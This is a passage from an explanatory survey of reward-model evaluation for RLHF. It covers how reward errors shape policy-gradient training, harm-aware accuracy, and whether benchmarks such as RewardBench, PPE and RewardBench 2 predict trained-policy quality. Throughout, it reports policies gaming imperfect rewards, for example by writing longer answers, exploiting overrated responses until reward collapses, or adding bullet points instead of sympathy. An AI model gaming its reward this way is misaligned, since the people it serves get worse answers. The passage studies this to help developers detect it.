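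Reward variance describes all of a policy's responses at once. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study the effect of a wrong reward for one particular response. Their theory makes strong simplifying assumptions. It covers a single prompt with a finite list of responses and a *linear softmax* policy, in which each response has a fixed list of features and its logit is a weighted sum of them. It also assumes that training uses the exact gradient instead of an estimate from samples, and takes very small steps. When the feature lists are unrelated, the push on each logit is again $\pi(y)(r(y)-V)$, and most of their conclusions follow from the two factors $\pi(y)$ and $r(y)-V$.

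Errors on low-scored responses are usually harmless because of the second factor, $r(y)-V$. Training pushes down any response whose reward is below the average, $V$. If a terrible reply should get −1 and the reward model gives it −0.5, training still pushes it down as long as $V$ is above −0.5. The exception is a low-scored response that should have received the highest reward, since the policy then misses the best answer.

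The first factor, $\pi(y)$, does the same for responses that the policy almost never gives. An error on a response with a probability of one in a billion has almost no influence at first, even if training uses the exact gradient, which takes every response into account. But in the bound that Shang and colleagues prove, the highest starting probability at which such an error is guaranteed to stay harmless shrinks exponentially with the length of training. Rare, overrated responses can therefore be harmless early in training and still cause over-optimisation later.

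A reward error can even help. Shang and colleagues ran a numerical experiment with five responses. The best has a true reward of 1 but a starting probability of only 0.05. A mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.5. The other three have rewards of −1 and share the remaining probability. A telephone assistant might start out this way if it usually refers callers to the timetable and seldom names the right train. The table gives the first push on each logit under the true rewards, and under a reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre response −1.

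| Response | Starting probability | Push under true rewards | Push when the mediocre response scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each bad one | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.015 |

Under the true rewards, the mediocre response is reinforced eight times as strongly as the best one because the policy gives it ten times as often. The best response's logit rises too, but so much less that its probability at first falls. Once the policy gives the mediocre response nearly every time, the average reward is close to 0.8 and the best response is rarer than at the start, so the policy barely moves towards it. With the wrong score, the policy moves straight to the best response. In the experiment, the delay under the true rewards grew as the best response's starting probability shrank from 0.15 to 0.05.

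Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long. If $p$ is the best response's starting probability, training on the true rewards takes time at least on the order of $p^{-14/13}$, and training with the helpful error takes time at most on the order of $p^{-1}$. Because these powers are close, making the best response a thousand times less likely at the start raises the guaranteed ratio between the two times by a factor of only 1.7, though the real ratio may grow faster.

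The example also shows that a developer who compared reward variance only before training would choose the reward that leads to slower learning. The initial variance is 0.82 under the true rewards and 0.19 with the error, yet the policy learns faster with the error. The variance under the true rewards collapses later, when the policy settles on the mediocre response.

A low score for a mediocre response can help or hurt training, depending on how similar that response is to the best one. If their features are similar, making the mediocre response more likely also makes the best one more likely, so a low score may stop the policy from reaching the best response. If their features point in opposite directions, learning to favor the mediocre response can keep the policy from ever reaching the best one, so a low score can help. Developers seldom know which case applies, so this possible benefit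 is a poor reason to mark down decent responses.

Two kinds of reward error can harm the learned policy. The familiar kind is scoring a bad response above the best one, which leads to over-optimisation. The other is giving a middling score to a bad response that the policy often produces. Training can then stall with the policy still producing that response, even though the reward model ranks the best response first.

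Partial credit can cause the same kind of stall. Shang and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on prompts with two extra instructions, such as starting with a verb and beginning each word with the next letter of the alphabet. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier than the other, the policy trained with partial credit sometimes learned only the easy one. The all-or-nothing reward taught both instructions in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. With some other pairs of instructions, partial credit succeeded where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

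### Harm-aware accuracy

Ordinary pairwise accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally. Shang and colleagues propose *harm-aware accuracy*, which overlooks mistakes that the theory considers unlikely to do damage. It still needs only preference labels, plus a sample of the policy's own responses to estimate their average score $\bar V(x)$ for each prompt. With $y^+$ the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one,

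$$\text{HAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\Big[r(x_i,y_i^-) < \max\big\{r(x_i,y_i^+),\, \bar V(x_i)\big\}\Big].$$

Suppose the policy's responses to a prompt have an average reward of 2.0, and the reward model gives the preferred response 1.2 and the rejected one 1.5. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because the rejected response is below the average and training would push it down. If the rejected response scored 2.5, both measures would count the mistake.

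Shang and colleagues tested the measure by training four language models with each of 13 reward models. They again used ArmoRM as the true reward and calculated both accuracies on 500 prompts from the training set. The table gives Spearman correlations, recalculated from their published results, between each accuracy and the gain in true reward. The last two columns show the share of the best available gain that a developer would lose by choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy.

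| Language model | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, harm-aware | Gain lost, ordinary | Gain lost, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.11 | 0.40 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo 2 1B | −0.21 | −0.18 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3 1.7B base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy helps with both Llama models, where the reward model it ranks first is the best of the 13. It is the same reward model both times, so this is weaker evidence than two independent successes. With OLMo, both correlations are slightly negative and the harm-aware choice is the worse one. With Qwen, the measure changes almost nothing. It can leave out a mistake only if the rejected response scores below the policy's average, which hardly ever happened with Qwen, probably because Qwen was a base model with no training as an assistant and its own answers scored lower than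 nearly all the test responses.

Thirteen reward models are also too few to establish whether accuracy is related to training gain. If the two were unrelated, their correlation would still fall outside about ±0.55 one time in twenty, and none of the eight correlations is that large. Shang and colleagues also tried giving less weight to pairs that the policy was unlikely to produce, but this didn't consistently help. They conclude that robust evaluation of reward models remains an open problem, partly because rankings contain little information about the size of the true rewards.

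### One reward model, four policies

The strongest evidence in the experiment comes from a single reward model, InternLM2 1.8B. Its ordinary accuracy was 82.8% for all four language models, because they shared the same test pairs. That put it sixth of the 13. A GPT judge then compared each trained policy's responses with those of the policy it started from:

| Language model | Change in true reward | Comparisons won against the starting policy |
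|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.22 | 70.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1.95 | 0.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | +0.28 | 62.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B base | −0.97 | 19.1% |

This reward model produced the largest gain in true reward of all 13 for OLMo, but the smaller Llama's true reward collapsed, falling by nearly the same amount in each of three runs. Harm-aware accuracy did little to predict this, at 85.0% for the smaller Llama and 85.4% for OLMo. The collapse was probably due to over-optimisation, with some policies finding responses the reward model overrated that other policies didn't reach in the same amount of training.

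Whether a reward model is fit for training depends on the starting policy and algorithm, unlike its accuracy on a given test set. A score that stays the same for every policy therefore could not have predicted these four results.

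## Do benchmark scores predict how good the trained assistant will be?

Developers usually have to choose a reward model before they can see how it affects their policy, and their main evidence is often its score on a benchmark such as RewardBench. Several research groups have trained assistants with different reward models and compared the results with the benchmark scores. They found that the scores predict the results of best-of-n sampling fairly well. For reinforcement learning, the scores help identify bad reward models but are poor at ranking the better ones.

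### How researchers test a benchmark

In a typical study, researchers train several copies of one language model, each with a different reward model but the same prompts, algorithm and settings. They then measure the quality of each trained copy and calculate the correlation between quality and the reward models' benchmark scores. If the correlation is high, a developer could have used the benchmark to pick a good reward model without training any copies.

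Each reward model contributes only one data point to the correlation, even if the benchmark has thousands of test pairs. With nine reward models, unrelated scores have a Pearson correlation beyond ±0.67 about one time in twenty. With 113, that threshold is ±0.18. Most groups can't afford to train 113 policies, so studies that train policies tend to compare few reward models.

Using one starting model and one algorithm makes the comparison fair, but the results may not hold for other starting models or algorithms. For example, the reward model InternLM2 1.8B improved two of the policies that Shang and colleagues trained and made the other two worse.

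The outcome measure can also make a benchmark look better than it is. Suppose a reward model and the model that judges the finished policies both give higher scores to long answers. Training teaches the policy to pad its answers, the judge model scores them higher, and the study reports an improvement that users would not notice.

### Votes from real users

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by having people judge the trained policies. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. One contains 16,038 pairs of answers from 20 well-known assistants, along with the preferences of 6,120 Chatbot Arena users. The other contains 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check, with 32 responses to each from a single assistant. The researchers calculated 12 measures of reward model quality from these data.

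They then selected nine popular reward models, mostly with high RewardBench scores, and used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to generate 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the researchers built one training pair per prompt, with the response it scored highest as the chosen one and another drawn at random as the rejected one. They trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one and does not sample new responses during training.

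In September 2024, Arena users cast 12,190 blind votes on the nine policies and some unmodified Llama models. The votes give each model an Arena Score, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The best policy scored 44 points higher than the worst, so it would win about 56% of comparisons between them. The table also gives two of the benchmark measures, both for difficult prompts.

| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Spearman correlation with the human ranking of 20 assistants | Arena Score of the trained policy |
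|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| None (original Llama 3.1 8B) | | | 1178 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

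In these figures, pairwise accuracy has a Pearson correlation of 0.71 with the Arena Scores, while the system-level ranking measure correlates at −0.05. Skywork Gemma 27B ranked the 20 assistants almost exactly as people did, but it had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs, and the policy trained with it scored near the bottom. As with other system-level correlations, averaging hid the errors on individual responses. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* therefore suggests using accuracy to choose a training signal and Spearman correlation to choose a judge that ranks assistants.

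Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their best measures and the Arena Scores. It rose to 0.80 when they used each reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories of prompt instead of its average accuracy. They suggest this is because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. On the prompts with checkable answers, accuracy and AUC were the most predictive measures, and mathematics was the most predictive subject, but accuracy on human preferences predicted the Arena Scores better.

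Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) gives RewardBench averages for five of the nine reward models. These averages range from 89.4 to 93.1, and their correlation with the Arena Scores is −0.65. OffsetBias had the lowest average of the five but trained the best policy. Five models are too few to show that the relationship is negative, but these results don't support choosing between reward models based on a difference of a point or two on RewardBench.

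PPE's own correlation is also uncertain. With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.22 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues compared more than 70 combinations of measure and subject, so the highest correlations are probably partly due to luck. Removing the two Athene models also lowers the correlation of 0.71 in the table to 0.28. The study is good evidence that accuracy on individual pairs is more relevant to training than agreement on system rankings, but weaker evidence for how well accuracy predicts the result of training.

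DPO also avoids much of the difficulty of reinforcement learning. All the training responses came from the original Llama, so the policy was never trained on new responses of its own that the reward model might overrate. Frick and colleagues suggest that measures such as the best-of-32 score, which did not help much here, may matter more for algorithms that are more prone to over-optimisation.

### Accuracy against another reward model

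Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested reinforcement learning without human judges. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. They optimised the policy, Llama 3 8B Instruct, by best-of-n sampling and by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, with no KL penalty.

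Their outcome measure is the gain in gold reward from optimising the proxy, divided by the gain from optimising the gold reward directly. A value of 0.6 means optimising the proxy produced 60% of the possible improvement. The table gives this ratio's correlations with the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench's prompts and responses, using the gold model's preferences as the labels.

| Method | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
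|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| PPO | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

Under PPO, the most accurate reward model trained a policy with an average reciprocal rank of 0.52, slightly better than the 0.50 it would get by coming second every time. Accuracy was therefore useful for predicting policy quality, but reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

In this experiment, using responses from the policy itself did not consistently make a test more predictive. The quality of the responses mattered more. For PPO, the most predictive tests compared very good responses with middling ones, presumably because training moves the policy towards responses of that quality. For best-of-n, comparing middling responses with worse ones was more predictive.

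Labelling five responses per prompt instead of two raised accuracy's Spearman correlation with the PPO results only from 0.64 to 0.67. Calibration error hardly predicted those results, with a correlation of 0.06.

Wen and colleagues also examined why equal accuracy can lead to unequal results. In the earlier case of normally distributed quality and independent noise, each extra point of predicted score brings an average gain of $d$ in true quality. Pairwise accuracy then determines $d$ exactly:

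$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{d}}{\pi}.$$

At 75% accuracy, half of each extra point of proxy reward is a gain in true reward, and at 90% accuracy, about nine-tenths is. Some of the reward models in the experiment did not follow this relationship. With one gold model, true reward hardly fell as best-of-n sampling drew more responses. With another, it fell noticeably under almost every proxy, including proxies with similar accuracy. This decline suggests that the proxies' errors were worse among the responses they scored highly.

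All ten reward models shared a base model and differed mainly in random label errors, which tend to average out in training. Reward models from different developers also differ in their systematic biases, so accuracy may predict the trained assistant's quality less well across those models. The 90 combinations reuse the same ten models, so they are not 90 independent results.

### Can a reward model be too accurate?

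In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. They saved each reward model at different points in its training, with accuracies from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. For all three qualities, the best policy came from a reward model that was less accurate than the top of its range.

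Chen and colleagues attribute this to the most accurate reward models overfitting and the moderately accurate ones giving more suitable rewards. When the reward models scored relevance, the one that trained the best policy gave higher and more varied scores than the most accurate one. The greater variation fits the finding that low reward variance slows training.

The evidence for a general paradox is weak, however. Three other reward models, with accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, scored the policies. They were hardly more accurate than the best reward models being tested, so they could easily have got small differences between policies wrong. The researchers also looked for the best result among many combinations of reward model and training length. If several combinations were about equally good, the top scorer would often fall in the middle of the accuracy range by chance. The experiment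 shows that the most accurate reward model need not produce the highest-scoring policy, which is a good reason to test more than one, but it does not show that developers should aim for lower accuracy.

### RewardBench 2 and the importance of lineage

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 on both uses of a reward model. Most of its questions have one correct response and three incorrect ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. For the best-of-n experiment, the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest. The models' RewardBench 2 scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the responses they selected.

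The researchers also used 17 reward models to train Tulu with PPO and measured the results on nine automatic tests. Tulu averaged 54.1 before PPO. Nine of the reward models had RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.7, and the policies trained with them all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. The best of these policies was trained with a reward model that scored only 55.6.

The researchers trained three other reward models on flipped preferences to make them deliberately bad. The worst scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2 and lowered the policy's average to 38.0.

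The remaining five reward models had good benchmark scores but started from a different model than the policy or used different training prompts. Three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu but differs in its later training. These three had the highest RewardBench 2 scores of all 17, between 69.4 and 72.9, yet their policies averaged only 54.5 to 56.4. The other two started from Tulu but learned from preference data with different prompts, and their policies averaged 57.0 and 58.5.

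The next table gives Pearson correlations calculated from these published results. It shows how much the choice of reward models affects the conclusion.

| Reward models included | RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 | RewardBench 2 and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Without the three deliberately bad ones | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| Only the nine good ones that matched the policy | 0.72 | −0.25 |

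Across all 17 reward models, benchmark scores seem to predict PPO results strongly, largely because the worst reward model did so badly. Removing the three bad ones reverses the correlation, mostly because of the Llama-based reward models. Neither correlation is a reliable estimate for other developers, since Malik and colleagues chose the reward models to cover a range of cases.

Other benchmarks have the same problem as RewardBench 2. Across the same 14 reward models, PPO results have a correlation of −0.81 with scores on the original RewardBench and −0.29 with scores on PPE's human preferences, even though PPE had predicted results well in the PPE paper's DPO experiment.

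Malik and colleagues repeated the training of the Llama-based group with a weaker KL penalty and still found the gap. They did not establish its cause. In a separate test, they found that reward models score text from the language model they started from slightly higher, so training with a Llama-based reward model might make Tulu write more like Llama. The lineage effect may also depend on the algorithm. In PPE's experiment with DPO, the policy trained using Skywork Llama 8B was one of the least popular, even though that reward model appears from its name to share the policy's base model.

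The PPO scores also come from the best checkpoint that Malik and colleagues found for each reward model, so a policy that improved and then collapsed kept its earlier, higher score. This may be partly why the nine matching reward models looked equally good. A developer who trained for a fixed time might have seen larger differences.

### Why best-of-n is easier to predict

Best-of-n sampling is very similar to RewardBench 2. The reward model picks the best of four responses in RewardBench 2 and the best of 16 in best-of-16 sampling. Both depend only on which response scores highest. Best-of-n sampling does not change the policy, so the reward model only scores responses that the original policy produced. Every reward model also chooses from the same responses, which removes the random variation between separate training runs.

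The result of reinforcement learning depends on reward variance, the learning rate and the KL penalty as well as on the reward model's accuracy. A small bias can also build up because the policy changes after each batch of rewards, so responses that receive too much reward become more common and are over-rewarded more often. Razin and colleagues add that benchmark prompts may differ substantially from the prompts used in training.

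In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, accuracy on mathematics questions also correlated more strongly with best-of-n results in mathematics (Spearman correlation of 0.61) than with PPO results (0.15). They suggest that different types of prompt influence each other during PPO training.

Benchmark scores predict even best-of-n performance only when the candidate responses differ enough in quality. Malik and colleagues first generated responses with stronger assistants, but so many of the 16 candidates were correct that choosing among them made little difference. They therefore used the weaker Tulu model. The correlation of 0.87 may be too optimistic for a developer whose policy already answers most prompts well.

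### Large reward models and long answers

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with reward models ranging from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, keeping the training recipe fixed. Their main outcome measure was ArenaHard, in which a language model judges answers to difficult user prompts. They reported scores with and without style control, a statistical correction for features such as answer length.

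The largest reward model produced the best result under style control. With the smallest, scores with and without style control differed substantially, and the training curves showed the policy raising its reward by writing longer answers. Measuring outcomes without style control would have hidden part of this failure. The policy trained on the 72-billion-parameter model also scored about 3 percentage points higher on a mathematics competition, while results on code differed by less than 1 point.

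The researchers found RewardBench a useful guide overall, but a higher score did not always lead to a better ArenaHard result. They suspect that differences between scores above 90% mean little and that how easily a reward model can be exploited matters more. They do not report a correlation. Since the judge was also a language model, the experiment does not show how much users would have preferred the best policy.

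### Right for the wrong reason

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides a particularly clear example of two reward models that had similar accuracy but led to different results when used to train the same Qwen3 8B policy. Both reward models were generative, so they wrote an explanation before naming the better response.

| | Qwen3 14B | RRM 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
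| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE's human preferences | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct HelpSteer3 choices with an unsound explanation | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Trained policy | Kept improving | Collapsed |

The reward rose steadily in both training runs, so neither it nor the benchmarks showed any sign of a problem. Lai and colleagues think the reward models' explanations did. In their example, a user is upset about freezing during a presentation. A reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply but cites the reply's bullet points as the reason. A policy trained on this reward model could learn to use more bullet points without becoming more sympathetic.

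Lai and colleagues counted a reward model's choice as correct only if its explanation also agreed with a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, this stricter score was 44.5% for Qwen3 14B and 30.6% for RRM 32B. They report that it predicts training results better than ordinary accuracy does. Training Qwen3 14B only to choose the right response raised its HelpSteer3 accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised its share of unsound explanations from 40.0% to 46.9%.

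Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and decided whether each reward model's explanation matched them. The stricter score therefore partly measures agreement with Gemini, and a reward model's written explanation may not reveal what determined its choice. The score also cannot be used on discriminative reward models, which give only a number. Still, two reward models with nearly equal accuracy on three benchmarks produced opposite results, which is evidence against choosing a reward model by accuracy alone.

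### Evidence from dialogue

Few studies have tested whether scores on a dialogue benchmark predict downstream results. Zhou and colleagues tested this for best-of-n sampling in long counselling dialogues, using four policies. Scores on their benchmark, *PRMB*, had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with the best-of-n results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The reported p-values imply that they compared only nine reward models, so this difference is far too small to establish that the specialised benchmark is a better predictor.

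The outcome measure also favours *PRMB*. It scores each selected reply by its similarity to the counsellor's original reply, so a reward model that recognised original replies would do well on both *PRMB* and the outcome measure, whether or not its choices helped the client.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can judge what suits a particular user. Its ranking of reward models had an NDCG of 0.93 against the ranking of their PPO results, but a Spearman correlation of only 0.37. NDCG, a measure from search engines, gives most weight to the top of a list. Another benchmark in the same comparison had an NDCG of 0.66 with a Spearman correlation of 0.03, so a fairly high NDCG does not require much agreement. The published Spearman values are consistent with a comparison of six reward models, and with so few, a correlation of 0.37 could easily be chance.

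Neither of these studies trained a policy over several turns and then asked people to rate the conversations. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* describes an October 2026 experiment that covers only the training. A policy talks to a simulated patient, writing up to four replies per conversation, and its reward is the average of the reward model's scores for those replies. The policy exploited the same weaknesses as in single-turn training. This suggests that single-turn runs, which take less compute, can reveal some of the faults that would appear in longer conversations. The reward model also reads the policy's earlier replies, so a habit such as starting every reply with "Okay" can affect later scores, and a benchmark with fixed histories does not test for this.

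### A cheap filter

The best argument for accuracy benchmarks is that they are quick to run. RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes on an 8-billion-parameter reward model, while a training experiment requires training a new policy and having a way to judge it. The benchmark would have rejected all three deliberately bad reward models. For best-of-n sampling, it can also help choose among the good ones.

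Critics of these benchmarks mostly focus on reward models near the top of the leaderboard, where a lower correlation is expected because their scores vary less. Suppose a benchmark has a correlation of 0.8 with training results across all reward models. Among reward models whose scores vary only a quarter as much, the correlation would be about 0.32 if the relationship were otherwise the same.

A narrow range weakens a correlation but does not make it negative. With five or nine models, chance could explain RewardBench's negative result, and mismatched lineage explains much of the reversal in the PPO experiment. Developers may also have tuned their reward models to the original RewardBench. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own, and they consider such tuning a possible reason.

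A developer can therefore use a benchmark to eliminate weak reward models, but a lead of one or two points is too small to decide between the strong ones. For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to a model from the policy's lineage, instead of downloading the finished reward model. The developer can then compare two or three candidates in short training runs on the policy they intend to improve.
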